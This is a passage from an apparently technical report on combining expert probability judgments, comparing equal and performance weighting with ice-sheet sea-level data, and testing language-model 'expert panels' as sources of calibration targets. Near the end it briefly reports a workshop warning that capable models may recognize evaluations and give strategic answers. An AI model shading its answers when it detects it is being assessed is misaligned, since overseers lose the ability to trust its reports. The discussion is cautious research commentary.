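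Budnitz and colleagues also suggest asking each expert both what they think and what distribution the whole informed community would give. An expert with an unusual view can then defend it while acknowledging that few colleagues share it. The second answer is useful for a target meant to represent a field, but it is evidence about the field's opinion, so the analyst shouldn't mix it with the experts' own probabilities.

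### Experts who share data and training

Equal weights require more than equal skill. Budnitz and colleagues add that the experts must be either independent, which they consider virtually impossible, or equally dependent on one another. Suppose the six glaciologists at 95% all rely on one computer model, while the four at 10% each worked separately. Counting everyone equally gives 61%. Treating the six as a single source gives

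$$\tfrac{1}{5}(95\%) + \tfrac{4}{5}(10\%) = 27\%$$

The second figure is probably too low, because the six may each have had good reasons for trusting the model. We can't tell from the panel's numbers where between 27% and 61% the answer should be, but the gap shows how much the answer depends on the assumption.

Shared errors also limit what a bigger panel can achieve. If each expert's best estimate has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and any two experts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ estimates has an error variance of

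$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, twenty experts are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more experts can never raise that above two. A correlation of 0.5 may be realistic, because differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variation in the ice-sheet panel, which corresponds to a correlation of about one-half. This is only a rough guide, since it is based on percentiles and not on errors in centimetres. Nane and Cooke report that differences between questions also outweighed differences between experts in their wider data.

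The linear pool doesn't treat agreement as additional evidence, so it doesn't get narrower when more experts repeat the same view. This avoids one kind of overconfidence, but the pool still reproduces any mistake the experts share.

The committee's remedy was to show every expert all the data and models, so that their estimates would at least be equally dependent on one another. That makes equal weights easier to justify, but it also means that errors in the shared material can mislead every expert. Keeping the experts' private estimates from before the discussion helps, because an analyst can see which experts already agreed and ask whether they had used the same sources.

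### A published distribution for the ice sheets

Glaciologists already have a reference distribution for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought together 22 experts in 2018 for *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), holding two-day workshops in the United States and Britain with the same questions and format. The scoring data discussed earlier cover only 20 experts.

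The experts considered two futures, in which the world in 2100 is 2°C or 5°C warmer than before industrialization and then stops warming. Bamber and colleagues specified temperatures instead of emissions so that the answers would reflect views about ice and not about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. For 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, the experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for three processes in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica: snow accumulation, surface runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces the wording of the questions, which specified the temperature, date, baseline period and unit (millimetres of sea-level rise).

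To add the processes together, the experts also had to judge how they depend on each other. If ice discharge in Greenland turns out to be extremely high, runoff may well be extremely high too. The experts estimated the chance that one quantity would exceed its 95% quantile if another did. For independent quantities this chance is 5%. In the usual bell-curve model of dependence, the link disappears at the extremes, so the model can understate the risk of a very large rise. Including the experts' judgments of dependence increased the estimates by roughly 15%.

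These are the performance-weighted results for 2100, measured from 2000:

| Ice sheets' contribution by 2100 | 2°C warmer | 5°C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 3 cm | 7 cm |
| 17% quantile | 12 cm | 22 cm |
| Median | 26 cm | 51 cm |
| 83% quantile | 53 cm | 112 cm |
| 95% quantile | 81 cm | 178 cm |
| Mean | 32 cm | 67 cm |
| Chance of more than 50 cm (interpolated) | about 20% | just over 50% |

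A model that gives a 20% chance of more than half a metre would therefore match the panel's estimate for the cooler world but fall far below its estimate for the warmer one.

Bamber and colleagues make the performance-weighted distribution their main result and put the comparison with equal weights in a supplement. They report that performance weighting did better on both statistical accuracy and information. A developer who uses equal weights should therefore expect a more spread-out target from the same panel.

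The upper end of the distribution depends heavily on Antarctica. In the warmer world, Greenland contributes 33 of the 67 centimetres in the mean, and West Antarctica 27. In the highest tenth of outcomes, which average 194 centimetres, West Antarctica contributes 95 and Greenland 60. Bamber and colleagues think the long upper tail reflects the experts' view that warming could trigger large ice instabilities. The disputed physics therefore affects the 95% quantile much more than the median.

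The panel expected far more ice loss than the IPCC had in its Fifth Assessment Report. For a high-emissions future, the IPCC estimated that the ice sheets would add 6 to 35 centimetres to sea level rise. When Bamber and colleagues adjusted the panel's results to a comparable temperature, the upper end of the panel's range was 94 centimetres. The panel's range was also wider than that of an earlier expert panel, whose results Bamber and Aspinall published in 2013.

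The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report is closer to the panel in some respects. Its projections for Antarctica, quoted in *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the Holocene*, use a 1995–2014 baseline. With low emissions, the IPCC expects Antarctica to add 11 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a likely range of 3 to 27. For 2°C of warming, the panel gives 8 centimetres for West Antarctica, with a range of 2 to 23, and almost nothing for East Antarctica.

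With higher emissions, the IPCC's central figure is still 11 centimetres and the top of its range is 31, when it includes only processes in which it has medium confidence. The panel's 83% quantile for West Antarctica alone is 46 centimetres in the 5°C world, which is warmer than that IPCC scenario. When the IPCC adds processes in which it has low confidence, under very high emissions, its 83% figure for Antarctica rises to 56 centimetres. The IPCC used the 2019 elicitation in preparing those projections, so they aren't independent support for the panel. A developer could use the panel's 2°C distribution with some assurance that other methods give similar answers, but the upper tail at 5°C still depends largely on these experts' judgment.

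## Whether performance weighting beats equal weighting

Performance weighting usually scores better than equal weighting, even on questions that weren't used to set the weights. It scores better because its ranges are narrower, though its calibration is somewhat worse. Almost all the evidence comes from calibration questions that experts answered in a single study, whereas a target for a contested question requires skill that carries over to outcomes decades away.

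### Results on the same questions

Colson and Cooke compared performance weighting and equal weighting in 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, using the Classical Model's combined score, which is statistical accuracy multiplied by information. Performance weighting scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies, and its score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting.

This proves little, because the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. Suppose ten equally skilled experts answer ten questions. One will come out ahead by luck, and a combination that favours this expert will probably beat the plain average on those ten questions but have no advantage on the next ten. Choosing the cutoff that gives the best score makes the problem worse. Even so, in 30% of the studies the weights without an optimized cutoff had lower statistical accuracy than equal weights. A scheme that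 lost even this comparison would hardly be worth testing further.

### Holding some questions back

The best test would be to wait for the answers to the questions of interest, but those answers seldom arrive in time, so researchers use cross-validation. They hide some of the calibration questions (the test set), use the rest (the training set) to set the weights, and score both the performance-weighted and the equal-weighted combinations on the hidden questions. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to train on eight and test on two, and the analyst averages the results over all of them.

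Clemen ran the first such test in 2008, hiding one question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of them, but chance alone would produce at least nine wins about one time in five. Lin and Cheng applied the same method to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting, but when they extended it to 40 studies the following year, they found no significant difference.

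Testing performance weighting by hiding one question at a time is biased against it. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) shows this with a coin. One expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combination gives tails 50%. Now hide one of the tails. The remaining nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, which raises that expert's weight to 80% and lowers the combined probability of tails to 32%. This combination is then tested on the hidden tail. Hiding a question tends to shift weight toward the experts who got it wrong. The same thing happens in the Classical Model, although its weights are more complex than those in the coin example.

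Later researchers held out more questions at a time. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and Colson and Cooke settled on training on 80% of the questions.

| Test | Studies | Questions hidden | Wins for performance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | One at a time | 9 |
| Lin and Cheng, first test | 28 | One at a time | Significant advantage |
| Lin and Cheng, second test | 40 | One at a time | No significant difference |
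| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible split | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 20% | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 20% | 42 |

If performance weighting and equal weighting were equally good, performance weighting would win 42 or more of 49 studies less than once in a million times. But the 49 studies include the 33 tested earlier, so only 16 were new. If the earlier results were unchanged, performance weighting won in all 16.

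The number of wins also depends on how the analyst splits the questions. In 2013, Cooke recommended training on fewer than half the questions and keeping at least eight for the test. In 2017, Colson and Cooke chose to train on 80%, which leaves only two questions out of ten for the test. They had good reasons, chiefly that the weights are then steadier and closer to those the study actually used. But of the nine training sizes they tried, this one tied for the most wins. Training on 20% of the questions gave 19 wins out of 33, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in four. On average, performance weighting was ahead at every training size, by factors of 1.2 to 1.5. This suggests that the advantage is real but much smaller than the factor of 3.4 on the original questions.

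### What weighting gains and gives up

Cooke and colleagues report that statistical accuracy on the hidden questions in the 49 studies averaged 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.56 on a test of two questions, so equal weighting was close to ideal and performance weighting was somewhat worse.

Performance weighting scored higher overall than equal weighting because its distributions were more concentrated. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, it had about three-quarters of the statistical accuracy of equal weighting but twice the information, which means its ranges were about half as wide. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.5, close to the overall ratio of 1.44 they measured.

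An individual expert's weight depends mostly on accuracy. Two ways of combining the same panel's judgments differ much less in accuracy than individual experts do, so the more informative combination usually scores higher.

For many decisions this is a good trade. A planner can do more with a forecast that the sea will probably rise by 20 to 60 centimetres than with a range of 0 to 80, even if the narrower range is a little overconfident. A calibration target is different because the model has to match its width. If the target is too narrow, a model with the right amount of uncertainty looks underconfident, and training would make it overconfident. A vague model passes if the target is too wide. A target that is too narrow seems worse, because people are more likely to act on a confident wrong answer than on a vague one.

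The gain also varies a lot between panels. In the 49 studies, performance weighting typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weighting if the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as high if it was below. In an ice-sheet study that preceded the 2018 panel, with ten experts and 11 calibration questions, performance weighting scored 0.62 on the original questions and equal weighting scored 0.25. On hidden questions, performance weighting scored 0.88 times as high as equal weighting. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts might use equal weights in such cases.

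Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, found a similar pattern when they applied the Classical Model to the Great Barrier Reef study described earlier. In the study's eight groups, equally weighted and performance-weighted linear pools had about the same calibration, and their 90% ranges typically contained 85% of the true values. Weights with an optimized cutoff narrowed the ranges by about a tenth of the span of the experts' answers, but in some groups they made the best estimate less accurate than that of a middling individual. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weighting can help, but that nobody can guarantee in advance that it will. They tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, so even this modest gain may be overstated.

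### Better point forecasts

Performance weighting can also improve single best estimates, although the Classical Model doesn't reward experts for these. Cooke and colleagues included it in their comparison of averaged and pooled medians:

| Method | Typical error, with the first method set at 100 |
|---|---|
| Average the experts' medians | 100 |
| Median of the equally weighted pool | 68 |
| Median of the performance-weighted pool | 61 |

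The reported improvements of 46% and 65% mean that averaging medians produced 1.46 times the error of pooling whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error of pooling them with performance weights. The two pooling methods therefore reduced the error by 32% and 39%. About four-fifths of the total reduction comes from pooling whole distributions, which requires no calibration questions, and only a fifth comes from weighting the experts.

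Even that fifth may be too high, because Cooke and colleagues don't describe holding any questions back for this comparison. Eggstaff and colleagues did hold questions back, and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions come from repeatedly splitting the same 62 studies, so they provide far less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

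### Are some experts consistently better?

Performance weights make sense only if differences in expert scores reflect lasting differences between the experts. The alternative, which Cooke and colleagues call the random expert hypothesis, is that the score differences come from chance influences during the elicitation, such as distraction or tiredness, and that any expert could just as well have given another's answers.

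They tested this by scrambling the panels. For each calibration question, they randomly reassigned the experts' answers, so "scrambled expert 1" might have one real expert's answer to the first question and another's to the second. This keeps every answer but breaks any link between one person's answers. Repeating it 1,000 times for each panel shows how the scores would vary if it didn't matter who gave which answer.

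If the hypothesis were true, a real panel's average statistical accuracy would be higher than that of 95% of its scrambled versions in about two or three of the 49 studies. It was in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the hypothesis may still hold in about a fifth of the panels. Nane and Cooke later extended the test to errors in best estimates. In 38 of the 49 studies, the best real expert had a smaller error than the best scrambled expert typically did.

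This is compatible with the finding that differences between experts explained less than 2% of the variation in the 2018 ice-sheet panel, because that figure is based on where the true values fell on average in each expert's distributions. An expert whose ranges are far too narrow, with half the true values above them and half below, has the same average as a perfectly calibrated one. The low figure means only that no expert consistently guessed much higher or lower than the others.

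The scrambling test is good evidence that experts differ, but it detects anything that affects all of one person's answers, even if the cause lasts only a day. An expert who misunderstood what a 5% quantile is, or who was ill during the session, would score badly throughout. To show that the differences persist, researchers would have to question the same people again months later.

Cooke and colleagues also go too far when they argue that rejecting the hypothesis means equal weighting must be worse than performance weighting. Suppose one expert's estimates are typically off by 10 centimetres and another's by 12, and their errors are independent. The first expert is better, yet the plain average of the two is off by only about 7.8 centimetres. Using the better expert alone would raise this to 10. The ideal weights, 59% and 41%, would lower it only to 7.7, and weights based on ten questions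 could easily miss the ideal by enough to lose this small gain.

Ten questions can identify very poor experts more reliably than they can rank good ones. Cooke simulated a perfectly calibrated expert and a severely overconfident one whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of the true values. After ten questions, the overconfident expert has a 14% chance of scoring higher than the calibrated one. If the overconfident expert's ranges contain 80% of the true values, even 50 questions cannot reliably separate the two. The scrambling results also support this, since random dealing reproduced the panels' very low scores less easily than their very high ones.

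### The dispute with Bolger and Rowe

In 2015 the journal *Risk Analysis* published an exchange between Cooke and two critics, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe. The critics argued that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits because expertise is so hard to measure reliably. In Hanea and colleagues' summary of the objection, experts may not differ in stable ways that can be measured well enough to set weights. Part of the difficulty is that calibration questions test knowledge of the subject and skill with probabilities together. A toxicologist who knows a pesticide well but states ranges that are too narrow could lose nearly all influence to a colleague who knows less but whose ranges are better calibrated.

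Cooke's reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objected that the critics had not used the extensive public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence could settle whether unequal weights are useful.

The later results weaken the critics' claim that stable differences are too hard to find, at least within a single study. Their call for experiments is harder to dismiss, because the 49 studies were professional projects meant to answer clients' questions, and Cooke acknowledges that analysts did not design such studies for cross-validation. In an experiment, researchers could fix the scoring rule and the split in advance, then vary how closely the calibration questions resemble the questions of interest. That would show how quickly the advantage of performance weighting fades as the two sets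 become less alike.

### Who ran the tests, and with which score

Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke, who developed the method, or from people who work closely with him. He is an author of the papers behind the last two rows of the table of cross-validation results, and one of Eggstaff's co-authors later wrote with him. The less favourable early results came from outsiders, but those studies also used the validation method that is biased against performance weighting. Cooke has published the data, so anyone can repeat the analysis, but independent attempts have had problems. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from the original studies' results, and that errors in Eggstaff's program had to be corrected.

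The main cross-validation counts also use the Classical Model's own combined score, which is the quantity the weights are meant to improve. Rongen and colleagues tried other measures of statistical accuracy. With the standard measure, equal weighting averaged 0.32 across the 49 studies, ordinary performance weighting 0.40, and performance weighting with an optimized cutoff 0.55. When they scored the same combinations with the Anderson–Darling test, assuming a smooth curve between quantiles, ordinary performance weighting still averaged slightly higher than equal weighting (0.45 versus 0.40), but the optimized version fell to 0.34.

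In the 2024 analysis by Nane and Cooke, the typical error of the best estimate was 84% with equal weights and 55% to 74% with the various performance weights. The optimized versions did slightly worse than the ordinary ones here too. Each paper calculated its weights and scores from the same questions, and both reused the 49 studies. They are stronger evidence against optimizing the cutoff than for performance weighting in general. Results from new panels would be more useful than another measure.

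### From short-run skill to long-run questions

Cross-validation shows that skill on some calibration questions carries over to other calibration questions in the same study. A performance-weighted AI target also requires that experts who do well on last year's ice loss, or next year's, be better than others at predicting the state of the ice sheets in 2100.

The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts beyond a single session comes from the IARPA tournament. The winning team, Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, picked a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people based on their results. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving 98% of the participants no weight. On a smaller scale, the team using the IDEA protocol also selected forecasters this way. From the third year, it put the previous year's best performers into a special group without telling them.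 Hanea and colleagues argue that past performance can be a useful guide to future performance. But the questions in their data usually resolved within 12 months and concerned events such as whether a government would release a prisoner.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether performance weighting beats equal weighting for questions decades away. Cooke mentions a few studies in which the answers to the questions of interest later became known, but that is too few to establish a general rule. Cooke and colleagues warn that if experts' scores depend on something specific to the calibration questions, the cross-validation results might not extend to the questions of interest. Hemming and colleagues say no one knows how distant calibration questions can be from the questions of interest before they stop predicting performance.

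Performance on calibration questions may carry over less to contested questions. Some of the skills measured, such as knowing how wide to make a range, probably help at any time horizon. But next year's ice loss will provide little evidence about whether the ice cliffs will collapse, so scores for predicting it can't show which camp of glaciologists is right.

Performance weighting can then do harm. If six glaciologists give a probability of 95% and four give 10%, equal weighting produces a target of 61%. Suppose performance weighting instead gives two experts half the weight each, and that short-run skill is unrelated to which theory an expert holds. There is a one in three chance that both experts come from the larger camp, which makes the target 95%, and about a 13% chance that both come from the smaller camp, which makes it 10%. Otherwise, one comes from each camp and the target is 52.5%.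 The average over many such panels is still 61%, but a developer has only one panel, and its target could be as low as 10% or as high as 95% for reasons unrelated to ice cliffs.

The 2018 ice-sheet panel shows how unstable performance weights can be. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the panel's 16 calibration questions. Seven of the 20 experts received the entire weight under at least one choice of questions and none under another. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports performance weighting as a method, but not any particular set of weights.

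Researchers could start collecting better evidence now by asking a panel to forecast the same quantity one, three and ten years ahead. They could set weights using the one-year results, then test whether those weights still improve the three- and ten-year forecasts. Some older studies in Cooke's database may also have asked about quantities that have since been measured.

### A rule for choosing

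For questions that resolve within a year or two, performance weighting is a reasonable choice if good calibration questions are available. For contested questions with distant answers, equal weighting in a linear pool should be the default. It is better calibrated on hidden questions, and it doesn't rely on untested carry-over. A developer should depart from it only if all of these conditions hold:

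- The panel answered at least 15 calibration questions that call for the same kind of judgment as the contested one.
- At least two experts have a statistical accuracy above 0.05. In Colson and Cooke's data, performance weighting typically scored 1.6 times as high as equal weighting when the second-best expert passed this mark, and 1.2 times as high otherwise.
- Performance weighting also wins on hidden questions from the same panel, with both small and large training sets.
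- Leaving out any one question does not move most of the weight to a different expert.
- Every theory that the panel considers defensible keeps a share of the weight that somebody can justify on other grounds.

The developer should set these conditions before seeing any scores. A single panel has too few questions to prove that performance weighting works, so the test on hidden questions can rule it out but shouldn't be enough to justify it.

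If only the last condition fails, the developer can use performance weights within each camp. It would weight one camp's estimates of sea-level rise if the cliffs collapse and the other camp's estimates if they don't, and treat the probability of collapse as a separate question. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it uses the scores for what they measure best, which is how well experts judge the width of their ranges.

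Calibration questions are worth asking even if the weights end up equal. Hemming and colleagues think the questions are mainly useful for showing which combination best represents the uncertainty, and a developer can use them to check how often the equally weighted pool's 90% ranges contain the truth. The 2018 ice-sheet panel would probably fail the fourth condition, since its weights changed so much when Cooke and colleagues removed three questions. A developer who wants a target for 2100 from that panel should therefore start with the equally weighted distribution in the study's supplement.

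## Using language models as the panel

A calibration target covering 300 contested questions would take about 18 human panels, each with months of preparation. Lorenz and Fritz reran the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation with copies of a language model replacing the glaciologists, and the rerun took 24 minutes and cost about $17. At that price, a developer could set a target for almost any question if the models' probability distributions were good enough. So far, model panels have given accurate best estimates when they had similar cases to compare, but they have been much worse at showing how uncertain those estimates are, which a calibration target depends on.

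### How Scalable Delphi works

Lorenz and Fritz call their method Scalable Delphi. It keeps the rounds of a Delphi study but puts models in every role. An analyst supplies the question, the evidence and the assumptions, and the procedure then runs as follows:

1. Each panellist gets a persona, a short description of an expert whom the model is told to imitate. The five ice-sheet personas include a specialist in Greenland's glaciers who reasons from their past retreat, and a computer modeller who widens ranges to allow for flaws in the models.
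2. Each panellist gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons without seeing the others' answers.
3. A model acting as mediator summarizes the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
4. Each panellist reads the summary and confirms or revises its estimate.
5. The final answers are combined. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for single numbers, the median for skewed ones, and an equally weighted linear pool when panellists give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

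### Accuracy where the answer is known

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on quantities with known answers. They took the published scores of AI systems on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, hid one score at a time, and had a panel estimate it from the rest. For the two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

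Memorization can't explain most of the models' accuracy, though they might have memorized one of the three sets of scores, which came out before their training data ended. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for those scores without supplying any others, the errors were about three to four times as large.

This test used only one round of estimates, so it supports averaging the answers of five personas but doesn't show that the mediator's summary and the revision help. It was also easier than a contested question, because the missing score usually lay among similar scores shown to the panel. On one set, calibration was worst where the system with the missing score had outperformed every system shown to the panel. Estimating sea level in 2100 is more like that case, since the ice sheets may behave in ways nobody has observed.

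The panellists' ranges were much less reliable than their best estimates. The ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals. Human experts' ranges are also often too narrow.

Other tests have found even worse overconfidence. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but longer reasoning did not consistently help. On American health data, the models' estimates also tended to be too low, with a median of 18% against a true median of 40%. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a developer would have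 to test them.

### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated an elicitation in which two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI help. On average, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5.0 percentage points and the Opus 4.1 panel differed from it by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to one human panel than the second human panel was. But it must have been at least 11.6 points away from the second panel, so its apparent accuracy depends on which panel it is compared with. The gap between the two panels is also a problem for targets made by humans. A developer who used only one panel would have marked a model that agreed exactly with the other as 16.6 points wrong.

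*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) reports higher agreement, but on an easier measure. Google's Gemini matched the direction of expert consensus on 84% of 32 items from past studies and on 95% of items in a new panel on insomnia. Agreement on direction is not enough to set a calibration target, because probabilities of 55% and 95% would count as agreeing.

The ice-sheet rerun compared whole distributions. Under the warmer of the two scenarios, the median sea-level rise for 2050 was about 6.5 centimetres for both model panels and 12 for the human panel. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human one. Opus 4.1's was closer to the human median, and the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study could have been in the models' training data, but they evidently didn't just repeat its results.

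Nobody yet knows whether the models or the glaciologists are closer to the truth, but Lorenz and Fritz showed that the models respond to evidence. When they added measurements made after 2018, which showed almost no ice loss beyond the earlier trend, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. The direction makes sense, but Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change was right.

### Why spread among personas is not uncertainty

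Suppose that model $m$, playing persona $j$, estimates a quantity whose true value is $\theta$. Its answer can be written as

$$x_{mj} = \theta + c + b_m + e_{mj}$$

where $c$ is the error that all the models share, $b_m$ is the additional error of model $m$, and $e_{mj}$ is the variation that comes from the persona. If every panellist runs on the same model, the spread of their answers reflects only $e_{mj}$. Adding personas averages this variation away but leaves $c + b_m$ untouched, so five hundred personas could agree closely on a wrong number.

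Lorenz and Fritz measured some of this variation when they repeated a study of ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays:

| Average difference, in percentage points | First round | After the mediator's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas on the same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| The same persona on different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

By the end, changing the model made almost nine times as much difference as changing the persona. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical general forecasters changed the panels' estimates by only 1.9 to 3.0 points.

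The mediator's summary can also make a panel agree on a mistake. According to the ransomware briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but four of the five Opus 4.1 panellists averaged over all victims and started from $165,000. The fifth read the question correctly and answered $575,000. It cut its estimate to $275,000 after the summary reported a mean of $254,000, on the grounds that it had been an outlier. The GPT-5.1 panellist in the same position kept its figure and noted that the others might have read the question differently. Once Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every panellist started within 6% of $550,000.

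Some researchers conclude that the spread of first-round answers and disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the spread of final answers. A developer should therefore keep the first-round answers and run each persona on several models.

An earlier test with the SHELF protocol also found that the choice of model mattered more than the role it played. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (*Had enough of experts?*, 2024) asked models for distributions of typical effect sizes and correlations in psychology, with and without SHELF-style instructions, and compared them with the answers of six psychologists. Asking the models to play experts from different subfields made no noticeable difference. GPT-4's effect sizes centred on about 0.5, while most other models' were around 0.2 to 0.25. With SHELF instructions, some models gave extreme values more probability, but the models'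 distributions for correlations still had little in common with the psychologists'. Each model answered alone, so the study didn't test SHELF's group discussion, and the models are now several generations old.

### Simulated experts in AI risk modelling

Few experts understand both AI and a field such as cybercrime, so people who estimate the risks of AI have a practical reason to try model panels. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work at SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk. Its human panels use the IDEA protocol, and a single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI therefore also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Each simulated expert set a plausible range, checked its answer for over- and underconfidence, compared it with real-world expectations and gave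 a final estimate. The analysts then averaged the five final estimates.

The simulated experts' estimates changed in the right direction when SaferAI varied the attackers' skill or the strength of the defences. They also agreed closely with one of two human groups, and differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the simulated experts were given results from two benchmarks that test similar skills. These are useful checks, but a panel can be consistent and still wrong, and matching one of two human groups isn't a demanding test if the groups disagree.

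*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this approach. The report is cautious, although several people from SaferAI helped write it. Simulated experts reflect whatever was in their training data, and they are hard to validate where no true answers exist. Policymakers may also trust them less than equally accurate human experts.

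Jackson and colleagues also warn of "epistemic circularity", because the models estimating the risks of AI are the same kind of system as the models being assessed. More capable models may recognize that they are part of an evaluation and give biased or strategic answers. This makes a model panel an especially poor source of targets for questions about the dangers of AI. Jackson and colleagues call for methods that combine simulated experts with human oversight.

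### The circularity objection

Using a model panel to set a calibration target is circular in a more general way. The panel's distribution comes from what its models learned in training, so a model trained to match it can only learn what models have already learned. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that the ice sheets will add more than half a metre to sea level, and five personas running on it average 21%. The two figures would be just as close if the right answer were 60%, because both come from the same model.

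A panel of language models can use evidence that its models never saw in training, and averaging their answers removes some random variation. A panel of strong models could also improve a weaker one. But none of this removes the error $c$ that the models share. To find that error, a developer needs information from outside the models.

The most direct way to weight the models in a panel is to use calibration questions, whose answers don't come from the panel. Zheng and Zhang weighted models by their logarithmic scores on such questions. On the harder of their two exams, a mixed panel of seven models got 87.8% right with these weights and 83.8% with equal weights, while the best single model got 88.0%. The weights mostly prevented weaker models from dragging down the average. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence was also lower, at 1.8% for the weighted panel and 3.3%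 for the best model. In a panel of three similar frontier models, the weights made less difference.

Calibration questions can also be used to widen ranges that are too narrow. Hobor and colleagues divided each error by the width of the model's stated range:

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{u_i - l_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's estimate, and $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of its range. They then chose $q$ to be at least as large as about 95% of these ratios, and replaced each new range with $\hat{y} \pm q(u-l)$. If $q$ is 1.5 and the estimate is 30 centimetres, a range of 20 to 40 becomes 0 to 60. In most cases, this brought coverage close to 95%.

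The correction works only if the new questions resemble the calibration questions, so success on health statistics doesn't guarantee good ranges for 2100. It also doesn't change the best estimate. A model may have read almost anything published before its training ended, so the answers to its calibration questions should be newer than its training data or never have been public.

A developer can also build the panel from different companies' models, but this only partly exposes the differences in $b_m$. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula used earlier for human panels, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise this above 1.3. Some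 of the correlation is luck, however. If three forecasters all correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they all record the same error.

Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem, and models still share mistakes on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so the overlap in errors may grow as models improve.

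The third option is to have human experts answer a random sample of the questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains how researchers who simulate survey respondents use such a sample to estimate and correct the models' bias. In a simple version, if $m_i$ is the model panel's answer to question $i$, $h_i$ is the human answer, and humans answer $n$ of the $N$ questions, the corrected average is

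$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (h_i - m_i)$$

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested this kind of correction on models that predicted how people would behave in experiments. With human data for 25% of the cases, the typical error in the estimated effects halved, from 0.224 to 0.112. At the same rate, a target of 300 questions would need human answers to 75 of them, which would take about five panels instead of 18.

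The saving may be smaller for contested questions. Correcting the models' average error doesn't help much if their estimates are too high on some questions and too low on others. In studies of behaviour, the models predict what people do, so human data show whether the predictions are right. Experts' views on the ice sheets may themselves be wrong, so human checks can tie the target to expert judgment, but not directly to the truth. The experts should answer before they see the models' figures, which could otherwise anchor them.

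### Where a model panel is good enough

Jackson and colleagues point out that the accuracy an estimate needs depends on its use. A model panel is already good enough for testing the wording of questions before human experts see them. The ransomware misunderstanding would have been easy to find this way, and a false alarm would only require someone to reread the question. Model panels can also help developers decide which questions most need human experts. Strong disagreement between models from different companies is a good reason to convene a human panel, which may still be needed when the models agree.

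A language model could plausibly extend a human panel's work to similar questions if experts check a random sample of its answers, but nobody appears to have tested this for calibration targets. The developer should label the model's distributions as model estimates and keep them separate from the human ones.

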